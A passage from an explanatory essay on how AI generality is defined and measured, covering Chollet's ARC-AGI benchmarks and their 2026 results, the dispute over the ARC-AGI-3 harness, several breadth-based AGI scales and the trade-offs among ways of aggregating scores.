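| | Priors (P) | Experience (E) | Generalisation difficulty (GD) | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Preloaded system | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | about 0.11 |

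An ordinary test of skill would rank the three systems equally. The slow learner gets the same lessons as the quick one but needs them repeated several times, and information it fails to absorb counts again when repeated. The preloaded system loses credit because its 80 bits of built-in knowledge increase the denominator and also reduce GD by leaving less of the solution to discover. A program that contained the entire solution from the start would score zero.

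In Chollet's basic version, the system starts each new task with only its built-in priors. One-algorithm generality is therefore enough for a high score, although Chollet notes that others could extend the formula to learners that keep what they have learned. For a trained language model, the initial system includes the weights, so any relevant knowledge in them counts as priors.

### The puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

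Chollet's paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows an average of 3.3 pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. In another, the answer is the shape that appears most often. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells and ten colours. The test-taker must get the size of the answer grid and every cell right, and the original rules allowed three attempts.

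The format controls priors and experience instead of measuring them. Every puzzle has its own rule, and its examples provide a small, fixed amount of experience. The puzzles should require only Core Knowledge, a set of assumptions that some developmental psychologists consider innate. These include the ideas that objects persist, some objects pursue goals, one can count small quantities, and shapes have insides, outsides and symmetries. The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things. Chollet published 800 of the original 1,000 puzzles and kept the other 200 private.

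Chollet first checked the puzzles on only three people with high IQs, and at least one of them solved each puzzle. ARC Prize, which Chollet later founded with Mike Knoop, tested ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 untrained participants and released it in March 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles need more steps of reasoning than the original ones and take people about 300 seconds on average, up from 30.

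Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did worse. Chollet says they went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best private score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition. (*ARC-AGI-3* gives 53.5%.) An important new technique was test-time training, which continues to adjust a network's weights on the examples in the test puzzles.

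In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the test used 100 private puzzles and 400 public ones. Chollet called the result a "step-function increase" in ability and disclosed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles.

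AI systems took less time to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that a team from NVIDIA won in 2025 with 24% on the private puzzles, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. The team trained a fairly small language model on artificially generated puzzles and added test-time training. ARC Prize published the 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning private score rose from 24.03% to 91.25%. Yi-Chia Chen won, competing as Fields Model, and four teams passed the prize threshold of 85%. All the winning programs are open source and can run offline.

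*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Several copies of the model independently write programs that might turn the input grids into the output grids, and test them on the examples. Another component then inspects the solutions and revises the answers. Chollet suggested a similar search for programs in 2019, but expected researchers to begin by designing a special programming language for it.

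### The games of ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's 2019 paper criticised the original puzzles for giving test-takers little chance to form and test hypotheses. It suggested letting them interact with each task and scoring how much feedback they needed. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, does something similar with simple turn-based games.

Each game appears on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo command and a way to select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to discover both and then plan a route to the goal. The first level is a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries. For other levels, ARC Prize allows random play to win at most once in 10,000 tries.

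There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. *Schema* (2026), which tests a system on the public games, counts 183 levels in them. ARC Prize made the private games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics. To check that two games were distinct, it asked whether a program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

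The human tests took place in San Francisco, where 486 members of the public made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. The often-repeated claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

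The score compares the number of actions an AI needs with a human baseline. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how few actions they used and takes the upper median, such as the third of four or five. If that person needed h actions and the AI needed a, the AI's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The cap of 1.15 limits the reward for discovering an exploit. ARC Prize describes the maximum for a level as 115%, but the printed formula squares the cap and would allow about 132%. Reasoning and tool use don't count as actions.

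Later levels have more weight. In ARC Prize's five-level example, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. If an AI matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. A separate cap prevents very efficient play on early levels from making up for levels that the AI fails to complete.

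A score of 100% is considerably better than average human play, because the baseline for each level leaves out everyone who failed to finish it, and a person who is quick on one level may be slow on another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### The dispute over the harness

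When ARC Prize launched the test, the best score by a major company's model was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Models played through a minimal harness with the same short prompt and no tools. ARC Prize reasoned that a harness designed for these games would contain its designers' intelligence. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tried the harnesses on the other public games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with and without it.

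OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the minimal harness was itself a handicap. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics but scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI found two causes in the way the harness handled the model's context:

- After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them.
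- Once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, so the model also lost sight of its early moves.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and switched from deleting old messages to compaction, in which the model continues from a summary of a long conversation. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. These scores are not comparable with the 7.8%, which comes from harder private games.

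OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is good. ARC Prize objected to harnesses that contain strategies for particular games. The two settings contain nothing about games, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex.

By September, ARC Prize was publishing results for both arrangements. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with the provider adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

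The results at different reasoning settings help explain the gap. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% and 98.6%. Extra reasoning seems to have made up for some of the missing memory, and it made little difference once the adapter supplied that memory. A full test at these settings cost roughly $17,000 to $19,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 to $48,000 with the standard harness.

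The gap remained in the December results, which Faisal reports for three newer models.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not given |

GPT-6.2 Astra is about 20 points ahead of Gemini with the standard harness but only 2.5 points ahead with the adapter. The standard score therefore probably depends a good deal on how well a model writes notes to itself. It is still useful for comparing models under identical conditions. The adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered their thoughts from one move to the next.

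The competition systems, which had to run offline, relied on similar kinds of memory. Frieder's agents try short batches of actions and record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code in files, which they keep when their context fills up. No weights change in response to the test games. Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, while the competition's winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on the final evaluation. Alexis Fox and colleagues won the competition's separate prize for papers with a method that lets a model use code to search its complete history.

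All these results concern memory within one game. A model that forgot each game as soon as it ended could still score 100%, so the harness dispute leaves open whether a general learner must carry what it learns from one task to the next.

### General learning or preparation for the format

ARC Prize believes that training on similar puzzles has inflated scores on its first two tests. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the private test puzzles are no longer very new to the model, even though it has never seen them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports one piece of evidence from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which was given grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which are the colours ARC uses. It had almost certainly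 seen ARC data in training, though this doesn't show how much its score benefited.

In Chollet's terms, this kind of training turns a test of broad generalisation into a test of local generalisation. The 91.25% score on ARC-AGI-2 may have the same problem. The private puzzles rule out memorised answers, but competitors had more than a year to study the format. Frieder attributes top-ranked performance to many complementary choices in design and training, so the competition partly measures the work of engineers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. Before the 2026 competition, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* made a similar criticism of the company Poetiq. Its system repeatedly proposes, checks and refines solutions,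 and by the company's account had passed the human average on ARC-AGI-2.

Some weaker systems are better evidence of efficient learning because they start with so little. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the ARC puzzles with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions a 76-million-weight network, also trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network and scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, for a tiny fraction of a cent each. However, their program includes handwritten detectors for Core Knowledge patterns, which would count as priors in Chollet's formula.

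ARC-AGI-3 is better protected against preparation, because its private games differ from the public ones and its official leaderboard is for general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for the test. ARC Prize promises to discount targeted training only "to the extent possible", since outsiders can't inspect a company's training data. Under ARC Prize's standard settings, scores for the major companies' models rose from below 1% in March to 62.7% in September. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported scores below 1% for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so most of the rise came with later models. Training on similar games may have contributed, but Astra's result is still stronger evidence of broad generalisation than the 91.25%, because it comes from a general-purpose model on games with mostly unfamiliar mechanics.

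### What the scores leave out of the formula

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity, as Legg and Hutter's does. It also needs a probability for every possible course of training. Chollet accepts that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. He intends the formula to guide research and test design, and does not present it as the one true definition of intelligence.

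In practice, ARC scores omit terms central to the argument. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 count solved puzzles, and Chollet listed the lack of any measure of generalisation difficulty among the original test's weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3 counts actions, which captures some of the experience a system needs within a game, but doesn't adjust for what the system knew beforehand. Astra learned the games in fewer actions than most people, but it may have started with far more relevant knowledge, so the score can't show whether Astra or the people used their total information more efficiently.

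ARC Prize answers that the games are new and require only Core Knowledge, so extra knowledge shouldn't help much. But the organisation also says that the reasoning of current AI models is tied to the knowledge they acquired in training. If that is right, a model's extensive knowledge could still be an advantage, even in a game without words or familiar objects.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue about Chollet's paper, raises a broader objection to his definition. It accepts that learning efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all there is to intelligence. For example, a mathematician who learned slowly and then proved great theorems would do poorly by this measure. Chollet can fairly reply that the definition is meant to be useful and does not have to cover every meaning of the word.

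### Whether the tests favour people

The tests favour human priors by design. Chollet argues that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks, and that one can compare two systems fairly only if they start with similar assumptions. People and machines should therefore face problems that depend on knowledge people are probably born with, which puts a machine that lacks this knowledge at a disadvantage. He concedes that psychologists haven't settled what is innate and that the puzzles may not capture it correctly.

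The format of the games may further handicap models. People see a coloured picture, whereas OpenAI says that its models received each frame as text and had to read 4,096 cells as symbols. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize argues that models can cope with the format, citing the 97.1% that Opus 4.6 scored with the Duke harness. That score is weak evidence because it comes from one game, and the harness may have helped the model read the grid. Astra's 99.9% is better evidence, at least for the strongest models, because Astra finished nearly every level efficiently despite any handicap from the format.

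### Why ARC Prize plans a fourth version

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It treats each test as a measure of the gap between AI and people, so it expects to replace a test once that gap has closed. The need to replace tests also follows from Chollet's original argument, because developers can prepare for a published format, and the longer it is in use, the weaker high scores become as evidence of how a system would handle unforeseen tasks.

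Critics could call this moving the goalposts, because Astra with the adapter has effectively met the standard in *ARC-AGI-3* for beating the test, which is to match human action efficiency across the private games. But passing was never sufficient for AGI under ARC Prize's definition, since short, turn-based games with clear winning conditions are a small part of what people can learn. A series of tests like this can show that AI still lacks something, but not that nothing is missing, because there may always be another kind of task that people learn more easily. Legg's proposed search for such tasks has the same limit.

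Faisal reports that ARC Prize aims to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that require solvers to come up with new ideas as well as use known ones.

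## Generality as breadth across human mental abilities

Under a breadth definition, a system is general if it performs about as well as people across the range of cognitive tasks, such as remembering a story, planning a trip or working out what someone else believes. Unlike under Chollet's definition, abilities learned in training count in full. Testers must decide which tasks to include, which people to compare the system with, and how to combine the results when a system is excellent at some tasks and very poor at others.

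### Legg's two-stage criterion

Under Legg's criterion, a system must first reach human-level results on a broad suite of cognitive tests. People must then try hard to find something that people can typically do and the system can't, and fail. This search is necessary because no suite can include everything people can do. In the 2023 interview, Patel suggested milestones such as finishing the video game *Minecraft*, but Legg replied that no single achievement would be enough. Legg said that tests at the time left out understanding streaming video and episodic memory, which is memory for specific events.

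In a more detailed version reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, the searchers would have months to look for weak points and access to every detail of the system. Legg also distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks most people do, from full AGI. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

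If testers look for tasks that people can do but a system can't, and find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched. Suppose a system fails at 1% of the tasks people can do. Testers who tried 300 of those tasks at random would have about a 5% chance of finding no failures. If the system failed at only 0.1%, that chance would be about 74%. Testers who understand the system can do better than random, which is a good reason to give them full access to it.

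On social media, Legg has described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls this wording a subtle redefinition that moves the goalposts. But the wording was not entirely new, since Legg had already told Patel in 2023 that AGI means doing what people can "typically do". Marcus does have a point about how demanding the definition is, because matching a typical person is much easier than matching the best expert in every field.

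### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, including Legg (2023), proposed Levels of AGI, a scale that rates systems on both performance and breadth. They drew six principles from nine existing definitions of AGI. They judge a system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it or whether anyone deploys it. Physical skills are optional, but the ability to learn new tasks is required. Test tasks should resemble things people value in real life, and a definition of AGI should include stages of progress as well as an endpoint.

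The remaining principle is that AGI requires both generality and performance. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGIs, because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a huge variety of tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that coding and mathematics don't count towards a model's generality until it can do them reliably.

Above "No AI", the scale has five levels of performance:

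- **Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- **Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Expert:** at least the 90th percentile.
- **Virtuoso:** at least the 99th percentile.
- **Superhuman:** better than everyone.

Each level has a narrow and a general version. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. On most cognitive tasks, a Competent AGI must reach the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, those are adults who are literate and fluent in English. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at most other tasks, which made it an Emerging AGI overall. Genewein and colleagues still used Competent AGI as their working definition in 2026.

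Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality comes in degrees and is not a binary property. They propose their own scale:

- **G.1:** one task, such as a single game.
- **G.2:** a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
- **G.3:** several domains that draw on different abilities.
- **G.4:** most domains of human cognition.
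- **G.5:** all of them.

They place the Go program AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2. Each of AlphaZero's three trained networks would also belong at G.1, although someone who counted them as one system could argue for G.2.

The objection holds for the two-column table but less so for the definition behind it. Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level, which can be wide or narrow. A tester could report that a system reaches the 50th percentile on 80% of tasks and the 90th on 30%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is also coarse. It puts ChatGPT-3.5 and the considerably more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same level, G.3.

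A bigger difficulty is that nobody can calculate such percentages without an agreed list of tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that unambiguous ratings would require a standard set. "Most" is also vague, since a system could fail at a large minority of tasks and still qualify. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd prefers a later proposal because it names ten abilities instead of referring vaguely to a wide range of tasks.

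### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a leading account of human intelligence. Psychologists developed the theory by giving many tests to many people and applying factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

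Each of the ten domains is worth 10 points, for a maximum of 100%.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer an unstated rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
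| Working memory | Update a list of numbers, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
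| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each domain into narrower abilities. In long-term memory retrieval, for example, 6 points are for producing ideas fluently and 4 are for not making up facts. Both models earned 4 points for fluency and none for avoiding made-up facts.

The definition is a list of task descriptions, not a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. Without fixed questions, it is harder for a company to train on the answers, and Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend rewording questions to catch models that have memorised them. They acknowledge the disadvantage that two graders may reach different totals.

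The website for *A Definition of AGI* gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% score is for a model from 2025, so using it as an estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would be a mistake.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind, again including Legg, published another list in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). They argue that earlier schemes don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions (which include planning and resisting impulses). Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

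The testing protocol has three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and have an independent auditor.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. People and machines should get the same instructions and tools.
3. For each faculty, calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

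Burnell and colleagues do not convert the profile into a total. They recommend reporting the uncertainty in each percentage, because a task may not isolate the faculty it is meant to test and a model may answer the same question differently across attempts. They illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems and do not profile a real one.

Their human baseline differs from the others in ways that could change the verdict on a system.

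| Scheme | Comparison group | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Legg's criterion | Typical people | Human level on a wide suite, then a failed search for gaps |
| Competent AGI | Adults with the relevant skill | 50th percentile on most tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | A total of 100% |
| Burnell and colleagues | A representative sample of adults with upper secondary education | No pass mark |

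For example, a model that is mediocre at programming might outperform most adults, since most adults can't program. It would be above the median in Burnell and colleagues' sample but could be below the Competent level in Levels of AGI, which would compare it with programmers.

### What the Kaggle contest produced

Google DeepMind launched a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, to create some of the missing tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

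zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, describes Turn Bench, a set of simple games that won a prize for executive functions. In one group of games, the player can gather resources by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. The goal changes midway, so the player may need to switch strategy. In one game, the model Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake and then kept building. In another group, players must discover which creatures are strong against which opponents. A Qwen model found an ideal match on its third turn but spent about ten more turns rechecking worse ones, by which time the rules were about to change. Five human testers found the games trivial.

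Another entry tests planning by having models assign employees to shifts. Lothian (2026), in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, compares each schedule with the best possible one, which conventional software can calculate. The average score across models fell from 81.5 on the smallest problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on the largest, which had up to 3,360 slots to fill. The top model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 100 to 53.8. A test with only small problems would not have shown this decline.

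Both entries show how models fail at planning, but neither supplies the second stage of the protocol, because five testers are far too few for a human baseline and Lothian's scores are relative to a perfect schedule, not to people. zxsimon doubts that results on Turn Bench would carry over to real work, because the games don't closely match any job and nobody has shown that scores are stable when the prompt changes.

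### Combining an uneven profile

The total in *A Definition of AGI* is an arithmetic mean. Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is 81%, the same as that of a system that scores 81% in everything. Other ways of combining the scores give very different results:

- The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root.
- The harmonic mean is 10 divided by the sum of 1/score, so low scores reduce it even more.
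- The minimum is the lowest score.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 90%, one at 0% | 81% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Nine domains at 90%, one at 10% | 82% | 72% | 50% | 10% |
| All ten domains at 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Using the arithmetic mean assumes that strengths can fully offset gaps, because a point gained in any domain is worth the same. With the geometric mean, strengths can offset weaknesses but not a score of zero. Doubling any one score raises the geometric mean by about 7%, whether from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. With the minimum, strengths in other domains can't offset the weakest score at all.

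Which assumption is right depends on how much the abilities rely on one another. If a job requires both reasoning and memory, a system that can't remember the instructions will fail however well it reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. They also acknowledge that their total score could mislead, because a system could score 90% overall with 0% for long-term memory storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit it. They therefore recommend reporting the full profile of scores alongside the total.

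Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes replacing the arithmetic mean with an average over a range of assumptions. All the means in the table are special cases of one formula for n scores:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Fourati's score is the average of M_p as p goes from −1 to 1. It comes to 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5, compared with arithmetic means of 27% and 58%. (The current text of *A Definition of AGI* has 57% for GPT-5.)

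A single zero would make M_p zero for every p of 0 or below, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. A weakness of this method is that the result depends heavily on the number chosen. GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0%, because it scored 0% for memory storage. With Fourati's replacement it is 16%, and with a replacement of 1% it would be about 39%. The system with nine domains at 90% would have an overall Fourati score of about a third with the tiny replacement and about a half with 1%. Few graders could tell whether an ability is at 0% or 1%, so such a small difference should not change the score this much.

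As support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the two tests measure different things on different scales, and there is no particular reason for their percentages to match.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) measures coverage, the share of task families in which a system passes, instead of averaging scores. For each family, it divides the gap between the system and a group of experts by the statistical uncertainty in that gap. The system passes if the result is at least a chosen threshold, such as 2. This prevents very high scores in one family from making up for failure in another, but a system that passed nine families out of ten would have 90% coverage no matter how badly it did in the tenth.

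The profile of Burnell and colleagues avoids these choices, although they interpret it in a way that is close to taking the minimum score. They say that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties can't match the generality of human intelligence. This standard is stricter than it may appear. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. The real share is certainly higher, since people who do well in one ability tend to do well in others, but many people of average ability would still fall short in at least one.

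The minimum domain score is useful for deciding whether a system has any serious gap, but it is a poor way to track progress. It is 0% for both GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though GPT-5 improved in seven domains. The arithmetic mean reflects those improvements but is a weak guide to whether the system is usable as a general one. No single total works well for both purposes, so there is a strong case for publishing the profile of domain scores.

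### Why measure machines against people

Legg chose human intelligence as the standard because it is known to be possible and hugely consequential, but a scale based on people has a ceiling. GPT-5 already has the maximum mathematics score in *A Definition of AGI*, so a later model that proves major theorems can't score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they are measuring human-level AI, not economic value, and that they use the term superintelligence for systems that greatly exceed people. The label "human-level" could still be misleading. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because it will qualify only when its weakest abilities reach human level.

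A measure based on human abilities also leaves out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention LiDAR, which senses distance with lasers, and the ability to take in text without seeing it. They treat taking in text this way as an easier version of reading and suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. They expect to add other machine abilities to later versions of their list.

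Burnell and colleagues think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to AI. But they hypothesise that a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties they list would prevent a system from doing some real tasks that most people can do. This is plausible for planning and social understanding, but they acknowledge that researchers still have to demonstrate it.

### Whether human categories fit machines

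CHC theory is based on differences among people, which limits what we can learn from it about machines. If everyone did equally well on a test, factor analysis could not link it to any other ability, however important the skill was. A model may also have one skill but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. GPT-5 earned full marks for planning but none for adaptation, although both belong to on-the-spot reasoning, so its 70% in that domain is an average of very different results. Fourati recalculated the domain score with a weighted geometric mean and got 19%.

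Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by testing narrow abilities separately, and they stress that real tasks draw on several domains at once. They also cite studies finding that many AI capabilities rise with the amount of computation used in training. This suggests that models have something like a common factor, but not that their abilities divide into the same ten groups as people's.

Burnell and colleagues rely less on differences among people, because they also draw on brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. They make no assumptions about how a system works inside, which leads them to disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about how to measure memory. Hendrycks and colleagues separate working memory from long-term storage, and they regard a very large context as a workaround that hides a lack of long-term storage. Burnell and colleagues consider that division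 specific to the human brain and would measure only how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately.

If the aim is to judge what a system can do regardless of how it does it, the second approach is more consistent. Hendrycks and colleagues do have a practical argument that large contexts require a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. A test that lasted for weeks could check for such failures directly, without assuming anything about the mechanism.

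Tools cause a similar difficulty. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including built-in tools, because that is what people use and because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. But if a system can search the internet, a history quiz measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. They propose deciding for each test which tools to allow, and giving human participants the same ones.

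### Learning on a fixed list

Chollet's criticism of known tasks applies here too, since developers can prepare for any ability on a published list. Keeping the questions private helps, but the type of task is still known. The schemes also differ in how much weight they give to learning. Morris and colleagues make learning a prerequisite for generality. In *A Definition of AGI*, the ability to store new information is worth 10 points, so a system that learned nothing after training could still reach 90%. Burnell and colleagues list several kinds of learning, including learning from rewards, practice and watching others, and say that a robust system should retain what it learns.

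Legg's search for gaps is a better safeguard than a longer list, because the searchers can invent tasks after the developers have finished. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar check, the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs several days of work, which can include training, for either a computer or a skilled professional. The developers don't know the job in advance, so the system has to learn it. But one job would be weak evidence of breadth, and a convincing result would need many judges and many different jobs.

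Tests that last for days also limit what a tester may reset. Breadth definitions ignore how a system works inside, so most items on the lists would allow a package of separate networks with a switch between them, like the one that combines AlphaZero's three games. But the storage items in *A Definition of AGI* require a system to recall a conversation or a story from the day before, so resetting its memory overnight would guarantee failure.

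## Generality as evenness of success, separate from ability

Generality can also mean how evenly a system succeeds on tasks of comparable difficulty, whatever level of difficulty it can reach. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) proposed this measure in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* because "general intelligence" mixes two properties, ability and generality. A superb chess program that can't play noughts and crosses is able but not general. It could have the same average score as an assistant that reliably does simple tasks of every kind but nothing harder, which is general but not very able.

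Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wanted a number that a tester could calculate for a single agent. Their measure needs no list of mental abilities and no comparison group, whereas the common factor that psychologists find across test scores describes the group of people who took the tests.

### From a difficulty scale to a generality score

The tester first needs a difficulty scale, which gives each task a number h of zero or more. The number can come from the task itself, such as the size of a maze, or from how well other agents did at it. The tester then plots the agent's average success at each difficulty, ψ(h), which lies between 0 and 1. This plot is the agent characteristic curve. Four quantities follow from it, with both integrals running from zero upwards:

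- **Capability:** Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh, the area under the curve.
- **First moment:** M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh, which gives more weight to success on harder tasks.
- **Spread:** S = √(2M − Ψ²).
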